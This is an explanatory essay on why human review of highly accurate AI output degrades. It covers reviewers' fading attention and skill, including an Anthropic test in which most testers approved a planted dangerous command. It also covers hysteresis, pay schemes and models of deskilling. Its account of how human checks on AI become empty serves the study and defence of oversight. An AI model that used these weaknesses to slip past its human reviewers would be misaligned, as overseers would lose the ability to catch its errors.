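# How unpaid attention becomes lost skill: hysteresis in human review of accurate AI

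## Two ways a human check on AI becomes empty

Human review is a common safeguard on AI output. Before anyone uses AI-written code, a machine-drafted contract or an automated reading of a scan, a person checks it and either approves it or sends it back. The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of oversight for high-risk systems. But when a system is very accurate, reviewers almost never find anything wrong, so they have little reason to look hard, and those who stop looking also lose the practice that made their checks useful. Engineers knew about this problem from chemical plants and cockpits long before language models existed. Researchers have recently begun to model it formally, most of them in 2026, to find out whether the loss of skill can become permanent.

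In Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, an AI agent writes and runs code. Under manual review, the programmer gets a prompt to approve or refuse a command before the agent runs it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are safe, so this approval rate could be sensible. To test whether people would catch a dangerous command, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

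Why did the rest approve? Some of the evidence points to attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent puts up for approval, so they do push back on some things. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and nobody forgets in an afternoon what a destructive command looks like. But even the fresh testers missed five in six. Anthropic did not tell them what it was measuring, and there was no comparison group with instructions to look for danger, so the result cannot separate the tester who never read the command from the one who read it and saw nothing wrong. (The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing the prompts with an automated check.)

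Code review on open-source projects shows something similar over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Inline comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall.

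Yu and colleagues lean toward habituation, partly because they think reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more while inspecting as closely as before. That inference looks weak, because someone with good reason to trust a source also has good reason to inspect it less, and better code leaves less to comment on. They did not measure code quality, and they concede that if the agents improved, the rising approval would be rational. They also consider workload, but not the possibility that the reviewers had become worse at spotting faults, which could produce the same pattern.

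Other studies disagree even on the direction. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when the code came from an AI. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that studies using the same dataset as Yu and colleagues get opposite results for acceptance and review effort depending on which agents and projects they include. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of change in open-source repositories for AI research, including changes with no detected AI use.

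### Not worth looking, or not able to see

A *reviewer* is a person whose job is to catch errors in an AI's output before anyone uses it. *Review effort* is how much attention the reviewer gives a case rather than simply accepting the output. *Checking skill* is the probability that a reviewer who pays attention catches an error without the AI's help. The *AI error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong.

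The *stake* is what the reviewer personally gains by catching one error, measured in units of the effort of checking one case. If a check takes ten minutes and the reviewer values catching an error as much as five hours of his time, the stake is 30. The gain may be a bonus, a better reputation or a clear conscience. Harm to the public counts only as far as the reviewer feels it.

*Nominal oversight* is review that takes place on paper but catches few or no errors. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" and recommends explicitly testing people's ability to review instead of merely claiming that a human is in the loop. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* says oversight "becomes a signature" once the overseer can no longer do the work unaided. This describes only some cases, because many people who could do the work sign without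 looking.

Suppose three people each review 1,000 AI-written changes, 20 of which contain a serious error, and each approves all 1,000. A fully skilled reviewer in regular practice would catch 18 of the 20 errors.

Ines is fully skilled, but her stake is only 20. Reading everything would take her 1,000 units of work and bring in 360, so she doesn't read. Tom has a stake of 100 and reads every change out of a sense of duty, but he recognizes none of the errors. Ruth also has a stake of 100, but after years of approving without reading, she would catch only 2 of the 20 errors. That would bring in 200 for the same 1,000 units of work, so she doesn't read either.

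| Reviewer | Stake | Reads the changes? | Would catch by reading | Would a fully skilled reviewer check at this stake? | Nominal oversight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 20 | No | 18 of 20 | No (gain 360, cost 1,000) | Incentive-caused |
| Tom | 100 | Yes | 0 of 20 | Yes (gain 1,800, cost 1,000) | Skill-caused |
| Ruth | 100 | No | 2 of 20 | Yes (gain 1,800, cost 1,000) | Skill-caused |

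The three approval records are identical, so we sort the cases by the question in the fifth column: would a fully skilled reviewer check at this stake? If even that reviewer would not find it worthwhile, the nominal oversight is *incentive-caused*. If that reviewer would check, but the present one either doesn't check or checks and misses the errors, it is *skill-caused*. Sorting by observed behavior would wrongly group Ines with Ruth, since both leave the files unopened. Ines would start reading if her stake were raised to 100, but Ruth already has that stake and still doesn't read.

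An employer can try to measure the difference. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, proposes separate indicators for a reviewer's competence and vigilance. The indicator for competence is the reviewer's unaided catch rate on seeded faults, which are errors planted on purpose. The indicators for vigilance are the catch rate on such faults over time and how often the reviewer overrides the machine compared with how often the machine is wrong. The paper also holds that an operator who never overrides a machine that is sometimes wrong is not reviewing.

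*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) also distinguishes reviewers who defer to an automated aid from those whose competence has deteriorated, and its theoretical model focuses on deteriorated competence.

A reviewer can move from one condition to the other. Suppose Ines's stake was 100 when she was hired, but her employer let it fall to 20 and she stopped reading. If skill fades without practice, as studies of pilots and endoscopists suggest it can, then after a few years she may be able to catch 2 errors where she used to catch 18. Her approval record stays the same. The test result also stays the same, because at a stake of 20 even a skilled reviewer would not bother to read. When the employer notices the errors getting through and raises the stake back to 100, Ines is in Ruth's position and keeps approving.

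### Hysteresis and slow recovery

What happened to Ines is an example of *hysteresis*, in which a state persists after the change that caused it is reversed. The word comes from the physics of magnets, where a piece of iron stays magnetized after the current that magnetized it is turned off.

A more everyday case is a bus company that drops a rural route when the price of fuel doubles. The riders buy cars. Two years later fuel is back at its old price, but a bus on that route would now run half empty, so the company leaves it closed and the former riders keep replacing their worn-out cars. The route would return only if fuel became cheaper than it was before the increase, or if someone paid for half-empty buses until the riders came back.

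If a summer of roadworks drives riders away from a bus route but the company keeps running it, the riders slowly return over the following year, and their return requires only time.

A reviewer can recover slowly in the same sense. If the old stake is enough to make her start checking again, each check gives her practice, and her skill returns over weeks or months. Her employer only has to wait, though the wait may be expensive. If the old stake is not enough, she gets no practice, and waiting does not help.

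*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models this contrast mathematically. In its model, a period of heavy AI use can push a person's capacity below a critical threshold, after which it keeps falling to zero even if AI use returns to its original level. The paper calls this "structural hysteresis, not merely slow adjustment". The result depends on the model having two stable states, which real reviewers may or may not have.

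### Where the idea comes from

The half of the argument about people and machines goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave that same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. Knowledge of the process also becomes harder to recall, since people retrieve best what they use often. And the operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned under manual control, which later generations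 would never learn.

Attention also fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies all this to AI agents and summarizes it as "oversight degrades the overseer".

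Bainbridge described both losses, of attention and of skill, in 1983, but mostly treated them as separate consequences of automation and said little about incentives. If a highly motivated operator cannot keep watching, paying him more will not help, and there is no level of reward at which he stops or starts again. The part of the argument about how reward affects attention has to come from economics.

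Economists took up hysteresis to explain European unemployment. In the 1960s the unemployment rate averaged 1.9% in the United Kingdom and 0.9% in France. By 1985 the rates were 12.0% and 10.7%. Oil prices and tight monetary policy could explain a rise, but standard theory implied that unemployment would then return to its "natural" rate, and it had not. In *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, Blanchard and Summers (1986) considered whether unemployment raises the natural rate itself. One mechanism they discussed is that people out of work lose the chance to maintain their skills. They doubted that this effect was strong enough to explain everything, and put more weight on wage bargaining, in which workers who still have jobs set wages to protect themselves and the unemployed have no say.

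They also acknowledge in their paper that hysteresis is hard to distinguish from slow recovery. They say the term strictly requires that a shock never fades, but they use it more loosely to include shocks that fade very slowly. Using about a century of British data, they estimated that 0.93 of any departure from average unemployment carried over into the next year. At that rate, about half of a shock is left after ten years and about 1% after sixty, which is slow recovery. But the standard error was 0.04, so they could not comfortably rule out a figure of one, at which shocks never fade. A century of national data left the question open, so seven months of code reviews will not settle it for reviewers.

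Pissarides (1992), in *Loss of skill during unemployment and the persistence of employment shocks*, modeled skill loss as part of a feedback loop. When the unemployed have lost skill, firms gain less from hiring and open fewer jobs, so people stay unemployed longer and lose more skill. The effects of a temporary shock can then last a long time, and in some versions of the model the economy has more than one equilibrium.

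Later estimates of how much this matters differ. Sterk (2016), in *The Dark Corners of the Labor Market*, fitted a model of this type to American data and found a stable resting point near 5% unemployment and an unstable one near 10%, beyond which the economy does not tend to return to the stable point. The skill loss that produced this result was small, equivalent to two weeks of output per spell of unemployment. Gorry and Munro (2013), in *Experience, Skill Composition, and the Persistence of Unemployment Fluctuations*, found that the same mechanism makes unemployment fluctuations somewhat more persistent but cannot match the data by itself.

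In Pissarides's loop, the worker loses the skill and the firm makes the decision. A reviewer does both, so a closer model is Acemoglu's (1992) *An endogenous skill loss model of long-term unemployment*, in which unemployed workers choose whether to invest in keeping up their skills. If employers cannot see who has invested, the workers may all keep their skills or the long-term unemployed may all let theirs decline, depending on what employers expect.

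The idea of two thresholds comes from Avinash Dixit's 1989 paper "Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty". Dixit considered a firm that must pay a one-time cost to enter a market where the price moves unpredictably. Suppose it costs $10 to make each unit, and the interest on the entry cost comes to $1 per unit. An idle firm will enter only if the price is above $11. A firm already in the market has already paid the entry cost, so it will stay until the price falls below $10. At $10.50, whether the firm is operating depends on its history. Uncertainty widens the gap between the thresholds, because an idle firm has reason to wait and see whether a high price lasts, and an active firm has reason to wait out a low one. Dixit found that even small entry costs produce a wide gap.

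For a reviewer, the two prices correspond to two stakes. The *exit threshold* is the stake below which a fully skilled reviewer stops checking. The *re-entry threshold* is the stake needed to get a reviewer whose skill has decayed to check again. Dixit's firm faces the same entry cost however long it has been idle, but a reviewer's skill may keep falling for as long as she stays away. If it does, the stake needed to bring her back keeps rising, perhaps beyond anything the employer could offer. After poor incentives have led a reviewer to stop checking, when is restoring the original incentives no longer enough to bring her back?

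## Why a rational reviewer checks less as the AI improves

How a reviewer decides whether to check partly determines if restoring the old incentive will get her checking again. Her decision is easiest to work out if we assume her skill never changes.

She gains from a check only if the AI's output is wrong and she notices. Her expected gain is therefore the AI error rate times her checking skill times the stake. The cost is 1, because the stake counts in units of one check. So she checks if

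AI error rate × checking skill × stake > 1

and her exit threshold is 1 / (AI error rate × checking skill).

Ines would catch 18 of 20 errors, so her skill is 0.9. When the AI errs 2% of the time, her exit threshold is 1 / (0.02 × 0.9), or about 56, so she wouldn't read at a stake of 20 but would at 100.

| AI error rate | Errors in 1,000 changes | Ines would catch | Stake she needs | The same stake in hours, at ten minutes a check |
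|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 45 | 22 | 3.7 |
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 56 | 9.3 |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 111 | 18.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.9 | 1,111 | 185 |

If errors fall from 5% to 1%, the stake has to grow fivefold. The work of checking stays the same, because Ines has to read a correct change as closely as a faulty one to find out which it is. (If the new AI also wrote changes that took a fifth of the time to check, the two effects would cancel out.)

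More errors can therefore get through when the AI improves. Suppose Ines has a stake of 100 and the AI errs 2% of the time. She reads everything, and 2 errors in 1,000 changes get past her. A new version halves the error rate to 1%. A check is now worth 0.9 to her but still takes effort she values at 1, so she stops reading and all 10 errors get through. The AI's error rate would have to fall to 0.2% before its unchecked work was as good as the old version's checked work.

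The error rate that matters here is the one Ines believes. If she thinks the AI errs 0.5% of the time when the true figure is 2%, she will want a stake of 222 instead of 56. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how such misjudgments affect workers' effort as AI improves.

### What it costs to pay for accuracy

An employer who loses a lot from each error would still want Ines to read, and could try paying her more. In 2025, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the more reliable the AI is, the more it costs to keep a person vigilant. They called this the human-AI contracting paradox.

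Suppose the employer sees only whether each final output is right, and pays Ines a fixed amount for every correct one. At an error rate of 1%, she is paid for 99% of the changes without opening any of them. Reading them all raises that to 99.9%. Her pay for the extra 0.9% has to cover the effort of reading every change, so the employer must pay at least 111 units per correct output. The employer pays this on nearly every change, including the 99% that the AI got right by itself, which comes to about 111,000 units for 1,000 units of work. At an error rate of 5%, the total would be about 22,000.

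According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational employer facing this cost may delay adopting the better AI, do without the human check and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The last idea also appears in an earlier model, from 2020, described in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). In that model, workers "fall asleep at the wheel" when an AI makes most of the decisions, so an organization may hold back investment in the AI's reliability.

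The Wharton summary also suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. This would help, because the paradox is worst when errors are both rare and unpredictable. If the AI errs 1% of the time overall but all its errors fall in a recognizable tenth of the changes, the error rate in that tenth is 10%. Ines would read those changes at a stake of about 11 and could safely skip the rest.

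*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a limit on pay schemes that depend only on whether the final outputs are correct. The limit applies even to cleverer schemes, including random spot checks, bonuses for accuracy over a whole batch and comparisons with other reviewers' answers.

In their model the AI errs with probability p, and a reviewer who puts in effort e catches an error with probability q(e). The accuracy of the final output is

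1 − p(1 − q(e))

A little more effort raises accuracy by only p times the increase in q, so when p is small, even a much more careful reviewer barely improves it. To make the effort worthwhile, pay has to rise steeply with accuracy, with a slope of at least some constant divided by p. If the reviewer gets a fixed payment per correct output, the slope is the same at every level of accuracy, so total pay has to grow in proportion to 1/p. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case of this.

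A curved scheme can do better by being steep only at accuracy levels close to 100%. But adding up the slopes it needs across accuracy levels still gives an expected payment of at least C log(1/p) for a risk-neutral reviewer, where C depends on how much effort the employer wants. This minimum grows without limit as p approaches zero.

The minimum grows slowly, though. Cutting errors from 5% to 1% raises it by about 54%, whereas the fixed payment has to rise fivefold. The proof also doesn't cover every payment rule, only single rules that keep the reviewer working at every possible error rate. An employer who knows that the error rate is 1% could instead offer Ines a prize of 2,800 units if a batch of 1,000 changes contains no errors after her review. If she reads everything, she has about a 37% chance of winning, so the prize is worth about 1,030 units to her, slightly more than she needs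 to make the work worthwhile. If she reads nothing, her chance is about 1 in 23,000. The employer pays about one unit per change on average. But someone then has to find out whether each of the 1,000 changes is correct, and few people would accept a contract that pays them nothing almost two times out of three when they do the job properly.

The theorem also doesn't cover payment for caught errors, since a record of final accuracy doesn't show who was responsible for a correct output. A bounty of 112 units for each real error Ines catches would cost only about 1,008 units per 1,000 changes, because there are only 9 to catch. As errors become rarer, the bounty must still grow and Ines must wait longer between payments, but the employer's average bill stays about the same. The divergence is therefore specific to paying for accuracy. Yin and colleagues also propose avoiding it by planting errors,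 so that the employer decides how often there is something to catch.

### Doing, checking and accepting

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modeled a worker who can do a task by hand and chooses how much of it to give to the AI and how closely to check the output. They found that workers split into those who do everything by hand, those who delegate everything and check the result, and those who delegate everything and accept the result without checking it. A very small difference in ability can put two workers in different groups.

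The switches are abrupt because all the tasks in the model are alike. If the worker is better off delegating one task, he is better off delegating every task, so he delegates all or none.

In their main example, a correct result is worth 8 to the worker, a wrong one is worth −6, and he gets 75% of tasks right by hand. Suppose that doing a task by hand lowers its value to him by 1, and that he is so poor at catching the AI's errors that he wouldn't bother to check. Working by hand is then worth 3.5 per task (0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1). Accepting the AI's answer involves no such reduction, so it is worth 3.1 if the AI is right 65% of the time and 3.8 if it is right 70% of the time. He therefore switches from doing every task by hand to accepting every AI answer once the AI is right about 67.9% of the time. A slight improvement in the AI past that point lowers the accuracy of his work from 75%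 to about 68%.

The AI in this example is less accurate than the worker, so the numbers don't describe a very accurate system. But like Ines, the worker weighs the effort he saves against his own share of the damage, and the employer bears the rest.

In their model, the change from checking to accepting, which matters most for a reviewer, is more gradual. Each additional check finds less than the one before, so as checking becomes less worthwhile, a worker gradually does less of it until he does none. Effort drops suddenly only if the first few minutes of checking find almost nothing, or if most of the effort goes into getting started. That seems plausible for a long contract or unfamiliar code, where a reader has to understand the whole thing before a mistake stands out, but Huang and colleagues didn't measure it. Ines has a sharp threshold only because she checks fully or not at all. The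 switch from manual work to delegation also becomes gradual if the model includes a penalty that rises faster and faster with the share of work delegated.

They worked through one real example to show how an employer might estimate the model's quantities. A clinician's diagnoses matched those of experts in 44.7% of 38 cases without AI and 39.5% with it. The AI's own diagnoses matched in 36.8%. From these figures they estimated that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But the difference between 39.5% and 36.8% is a single case, so the estimate deserves little weight, and they present it only as an illustration.

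### Does a bonus change what people do?

These models all assume that people put in more effort when they gain more from it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) tested this for people who could either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. In its model, a rational person accepts the AI's answer even when he knows he is more accurate, if his advantage in accuracy is smaller than the effort of solving the task divided by the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer. If being right instead of wrong is worth 20 times the effort of solving, he accepts unless he is more than 5 percentage points more accurate.

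The experiment assigned 180 people recruited online to three pay schemes, 60 to each, and gave them five minutes to sort 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. For every picture, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The maximum performance pay was £1.80 under each scheme.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus only where AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
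| Extra for a correct answer of one's own | None | 3p | 6p, on half the pictures |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Final answers correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The bonuses had a very large effect on how often people accepted the AI's answer but almost none on how often people were right. One reason is that participants could choose to solve a picture without thinking about it. With a bonus on every picture, they chose to solve and then entered the same answer as the AI 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% without a bonus. Some must have genuinely agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they entered its answer to collect the bonus.

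The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on pictures where people tend to do better than the AI, while the bonus on every picture lowered it slightly. Participants with the targeted bonus accepted the AI's answer for 10.1% of the pictures that carried a bonus and 45.2% of those that didn't. That difference overstates the effect of the money, because the bonus appeared exactly where the AI was unsure and people had another reason to distrust it.

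So people do respond to pay, though not always by looking harder. The experiment offers little evidence about very accurate AI, because the AI was right on only about half of the chosen pictures. Also, a reviewer's expected gain from checking shrinks as the AI improves, but the experiment's bonus wouldn't, because it rewarded people for solving a picture themselves whether or not the AI had made a mistake.

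Other experiments come closer to the prediction that effort falls as AI improves. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes one by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters judged applicants' math skills from their résumés. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the AI blindly, and did worse than those with a poorer AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people checking facts online put in less effort when the AI was confident. Yet they gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, largely because they were overconfident about their own information. People can therefore put in less effort without trusting the AI too much.

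In all these models, the person's skill is constant. In Yin and colleagues' model, a given amount of effort always catches the same share of errors. Huang and colleagues list skill loss as a topic for future work, and the picture experiment gave participants only five minutes, which left little time for their skill to decline. When skill is constant, the exit and re-entry thresholds are equal. If an employer let Ines's stake fall from 100 to 20 for five years and then restored it, she would immediately start reading again and catch 18 of every 20 errors, as before.

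## How less checking becomes less skill

If Ines stops reading for five years, her skill will decline. Modelers estimate how fast skill falls and returns using an equation for how a person's skill changes over a short time, given her current skill and how much she practices. Recent models of AI and deskilling use three main versions of this equation. In all three, less practice means less skill, but they differ on how far skill falls and how hard it is to regain.

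The equations describe a person's ability to do a task without AI rather than their skill at checking AI's work. The two probably rise and fall together, since a programmer who can no longer write a database query will struggle to find the errors in one. We assume for now that the two abilities are the same, and that reading a change carefully gives Ines as much practice as writing it.

### Skill in proportion to practice

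Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, use the simplest version. A person learns from the tasks she does herself and forgets through the tasks she hands to AI. If u is the share she hands over and k is the speed of both learning and forgetting, then

change in skill = k(1 − u)(potential − skill) − k × u × skill

The first term is learning, which is fastest when she is furthest below her potential. The second is forgetting, which removes a fixed fraction of whatever skill she has left. Added together, they come to

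change in skill = k[(1 − u) × potential − skill]

So her skill moves toward (1 − u) × potential and stays there. For example, if she uses AI for half her work, her skill ends up at half her potential.

Suppose Ines's potential is 0.9 and k is 0.5 per year. If she stops reading altogether, she would catch about 11 of 20 errors after one year, 7 after two, and 2 after about four and a half. If she went back to reading everything, she would close half the gap to her old skill in about 17 months, however far her skill had fallen, and half of the remaining gap in another 17.

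A person who hands over half her work settles at half of her potential only because learning and forgetting happen at the same speed. If forgetting is four times slower than learning, she settles at 80%. Caosun and Aral note that their main results hold even if the speeds differ. In either case, a small cut in practice reduces her skill only a little, and she can recover no matter how much practice she has lost.

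Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, uses the same law with separate speeds but defines the ceiling as the share of the tool's workings that a user can reconstruct for herself. That share is near one for a map and low for satellite navigation, which hides how it chose the route. A user of an opaque tool can therefore learn little, however much she practices. This may be right for someone who learns her way around a city from satellite navigation. It fits less well for a reviewer who learned her trade before the AI arrived, because in Krakauer's equation the tool's opacity limits her skill even if she never uses the tool.

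### Learning that requires skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume that people learn by building on what they already know, as a student needs algebra before calculus. They multiply the learning term by existing skill. With full skill set at 1, their law is

change in skill = α(skill + ε)(1 − skill)(1 − u) − β × u × skill

where α is the learning rate and β the forgetting rate. The small number ε stands for the capacity to relearn that remains when skill is gone. Learning is now slow for near-beginners as well as for near-experts, and fastest in between.

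This makes a large difference to someone coming back. The table shows how long a person who does all her work unaided takes to return to a skill of 0.5. The learning rate is 0.05 per unit of time throughout. If the unit is a week, 92 units is a little under two years.

| Skill at the start | Linear law | Learning needs skill, ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 44 | 42 | 22 |
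| 0.01 | 14 | 92 | 78 | 28 |
| 0.001 | 14 | 138 | 90 | 29 |
| 0 | 14 | Never | 92 | 29 |

In the ε = 0 column, each tenfold fall in starting skill adds a little under 50 units of relearning time, so relearning time grows with the logarithm of the factor by which skill has fallen. A person who has stopped practicing loses a constant fraction of her skill each period, so her relearning time grows steadily with her time away. If learning and forgetting have equal rates, every extra year away adds about a year of relearning. Under the linear law, by contrast, someone away for thirty years needs hardly longer to relearn than someone away for five.

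Park and colleagues say that recovering from zero to 0.5 with ε at 0.01 would take about 2,000 units, far beyond any institution's planning horizon. Their own equation gives 92. The larger figure, 1/(αε), assumes that recovery stays at its very slow starting speed, when in fact it accelerates because each gain in skill makes the next one easier. Elsewhere in the paper they report a recovery time of 77.8, close to the table's figure for a start at 0.01. They also connect the low value of ε with skill lost by a whole institution, and 0.25 with what an individual retains. Their numbers therefore imply that a single reviewer's skill would recover, but about twice as slowly as under the linear law.

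The law also changes where skill comes to rest. Leaving ε out, a person who hands over a fixed share u settles at

1 − (β/α) × u/(1 − u)

which reaches zero when u is α/(α + β). With equal rates, someone who hands over a third of her work keeps half her skill, and someone who hands over half keeps none. Under the linear law those two people would keep two thirds and one half.

It would be easy to conclude that skill collapses whenever learning depends on existing skill, but the result depends on where the dependence goes in the equation. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, multiply both learning and forgetting by skill × (1 − skill). A person near zero then learns slowly but also forgets slowly, and the multiplier cancels out of the resting level. If she hands over a share u, and Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning, she settles at

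(1 − u)/(1 − u + Δu)

This is the same result the linear law gives when the speeds are unequal. When Δ is 1, half-time use again leads to half of full skill. Huang and Vishnoi chose the multiplier mainly because it keeps skill between zero and one, and they say it is not a claim about how people learn.

Park and colleagues also acknowledge that existing data support their rates of decay but not the structure of their model. Following people who return to unaided work after a long absence could help tell the laws apart. Under the linear law, they would improve fastest in the first weeks, whereas if learning depends on existing skill, those who have lost the most would improve slowly at first and then speed up.

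### When only failures teach

In the first two laws, a task done without AI counts as practice whether or not the AI could have done it. But a reviewer works in a process where the AI attempts everything first, so she may have to think for herself only when it fails. *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling* (Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo, 2025) presents an early version of this idea, in which people do the task themselves only when they lack access to AI or choose not to use it.

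Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, connect practice to the AI's reliability. Let π be the probability that the AI fails, and h the *engagement share*, the part of the work in which the employer keeps a person actively involved. For a worker who is less capable than the AI, the two forces on skill are

learning = φ × h × π × (1 − π) × gap

erosion = γ × (1 − h) × (1 − π) × gap

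where φ is the learning rate, γ the erosion rate, and the gap is the distance between the AI's capability and the worker's. Failures provide the practice. The factor (1 − π) appears in learning because a worker also needs good AI output to learn from, and in erosion because people lose skill by leaning on an AI that works.

Skill holds steady when learning equals erosion. The gap and the (1 − π) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves φπh = γ(1 − h), or

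h = γ/(φπ + γ)

This is the *minimum engagement share*. If the employer keeps people engaged in a smaller part of the work, their skill falls.

*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on whether liability contracts can reveal which professionals have kept their skills, applies this law to five occupations, with numerical values for each. The last column below gives the results of the same formula for an AI that fails only 2% of the time.

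| Occupation | AI failure rate (π) | Learning rate (φ) | Erosion rate (γ) | Minimum engagement share | Same, if the AI fails 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Legal research | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Radiology | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Audit | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Social work | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

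Bauer describes a *reliability paradox*, in which the better the AI is, the more of the work people have to do to stay able to replace it. Each case a radiologist works on raises her skill by φπ = 0.04 on average, because the AI fails on only one case in ten. Each case she leaves to the AI lowers it by 0.45, so she needs about 11 worked cases to make up for one she lets through. If the AI's failure rate falls to 2%, a worked case adds only 0.008, and she needs 56. Improving the AI reduces what she learns from each worked case but doesn't change what she loses by skipping one. At a 10% failure rate, a department that kept to the 11-to-1 ratio would save its radiologists' labor on only 8% of their scans, which removes most of the reason for buying the AI.

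Bauer set these rates by judgment and did not estimate them, so the 92% figure for radiology is uncertain. The erosion rate for radiology relies on a disputed study of colonoscopy. The 30% failure rate for software comes from studies of security flaws in code written by GitHub's Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when the tools were far weaker than those programmers now use. Raising or lowering the erosion rate by half moves the radiology figure between 0.85 and 0.94 and the software figure between 0.60 and 0.82, but the direction of the paradox stays the same.

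The shape of the law is more open to doubt. Because learning and erosion both scale with the same gap, skill has no intermediate resting level. It climbs toward the AI's level above the minimum share and falls to zero below it, with the decline speeding up as the gap widens. In the first two laws, forgetting slows down as less skill remains, which seems more natural. If erosion here were also proportional to remaining skill, a radiologist who worked on 92% of her cases would settle at half the AI's level instead of staying where she started.

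The paradox also depends on people learning from the AI's failures. Singh and colleagues consider other ways learning might vary with reliability. If people learn from watching the AI succeed, so that learning is proportional to 1 − π alone, the minimum share becomes γ/(φ + γ), which doesn't depend on the AI's reliability.

Failures in review also differ from failures in these models. For Singh and colleagues, a failure means that the AI cannot do the job and the worker takes over, so she knows about it. A reviewer, however, has to find faulty outputs that look like all the others. If nobody tells Ines about the errors she misses, she can learn only from those she catches, and the amount she learns from a worked case is φ × π × skill. With the software figures in the table, she would then need an engagement share of 0.77 to hold her skill at 0.9, but 0.97 to hold it at 0.1. Neither model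 includes this effect, which would bring back the difficulty in the second law, where a reviewer who has lost her skill has also lost most of her chances to practice.

### Is checking practice?

The equations so far don't describe in detail what a reviewer does all day. Suppose Ines opens all 1,000 changes, reads each one carefully, finds 18 errors and approves the rest. How engaged was she?

The formula predicts opposite outcomes for this conscientious reviewer, depending on the definition of engagement. Singh and colleagues count careful review and verification as engagement, so by their definition she was fully engaged and her skill will rise if it can. Bauer defines engagement as the share of cases in which a person works on the problem herself instead of approving the machine's output. By that definition the reviewer was barely engaged, and her skill will fall at close to the maximum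 rate.

Bauer also offers a version in between, in which actively checking a correct output teaches a fraction v of what dealing with a failure teaches. An engaged case is then worth φ when the AI has failed and vφ when it has not, and the minimum share becomes

h = γ/(φ[v + π(1 − v)] + γ)

If v is 0.5, the radiology figure drops from 0.92 to 0.67. The paradox still holds for any v below 1, but at 0.5 it is much weaker, since cutting the AI's failure rate from 10% to 2% raises the required share only from 0.67 to 0.69. How much people learn from checking correct work would then matter far more than how often the AI is wrong.

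Bauer believes that v is close to zero, citing a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which an incorrect AI suggestion cut inexperienced readers' correct ratings of mammograms from 79.7% to 19.8%. But that experiment measured how badly a wrong suggestion misleads readers in the moment, which doesn't determine how much they learn. A reader who is misled once can still learn from a hundred correct readings, for example. The result therefore doesn't estimate v, which Bauer calls the most valuable parameter to estimate directly.

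How much skill checking maintains probably depends on how a person checks. Krakauer counts output as practice when the user has "reconstructed and verified" it, and counts accepting it as the opposite. If Ines decides how she would fix a bug before she looks at the AI's fix, and then compares the two, she uses nearly all the skills she would need to write the fix herself. If she starts by reading the AI's fix and looking for errors, she practices following someone else's reasoning.

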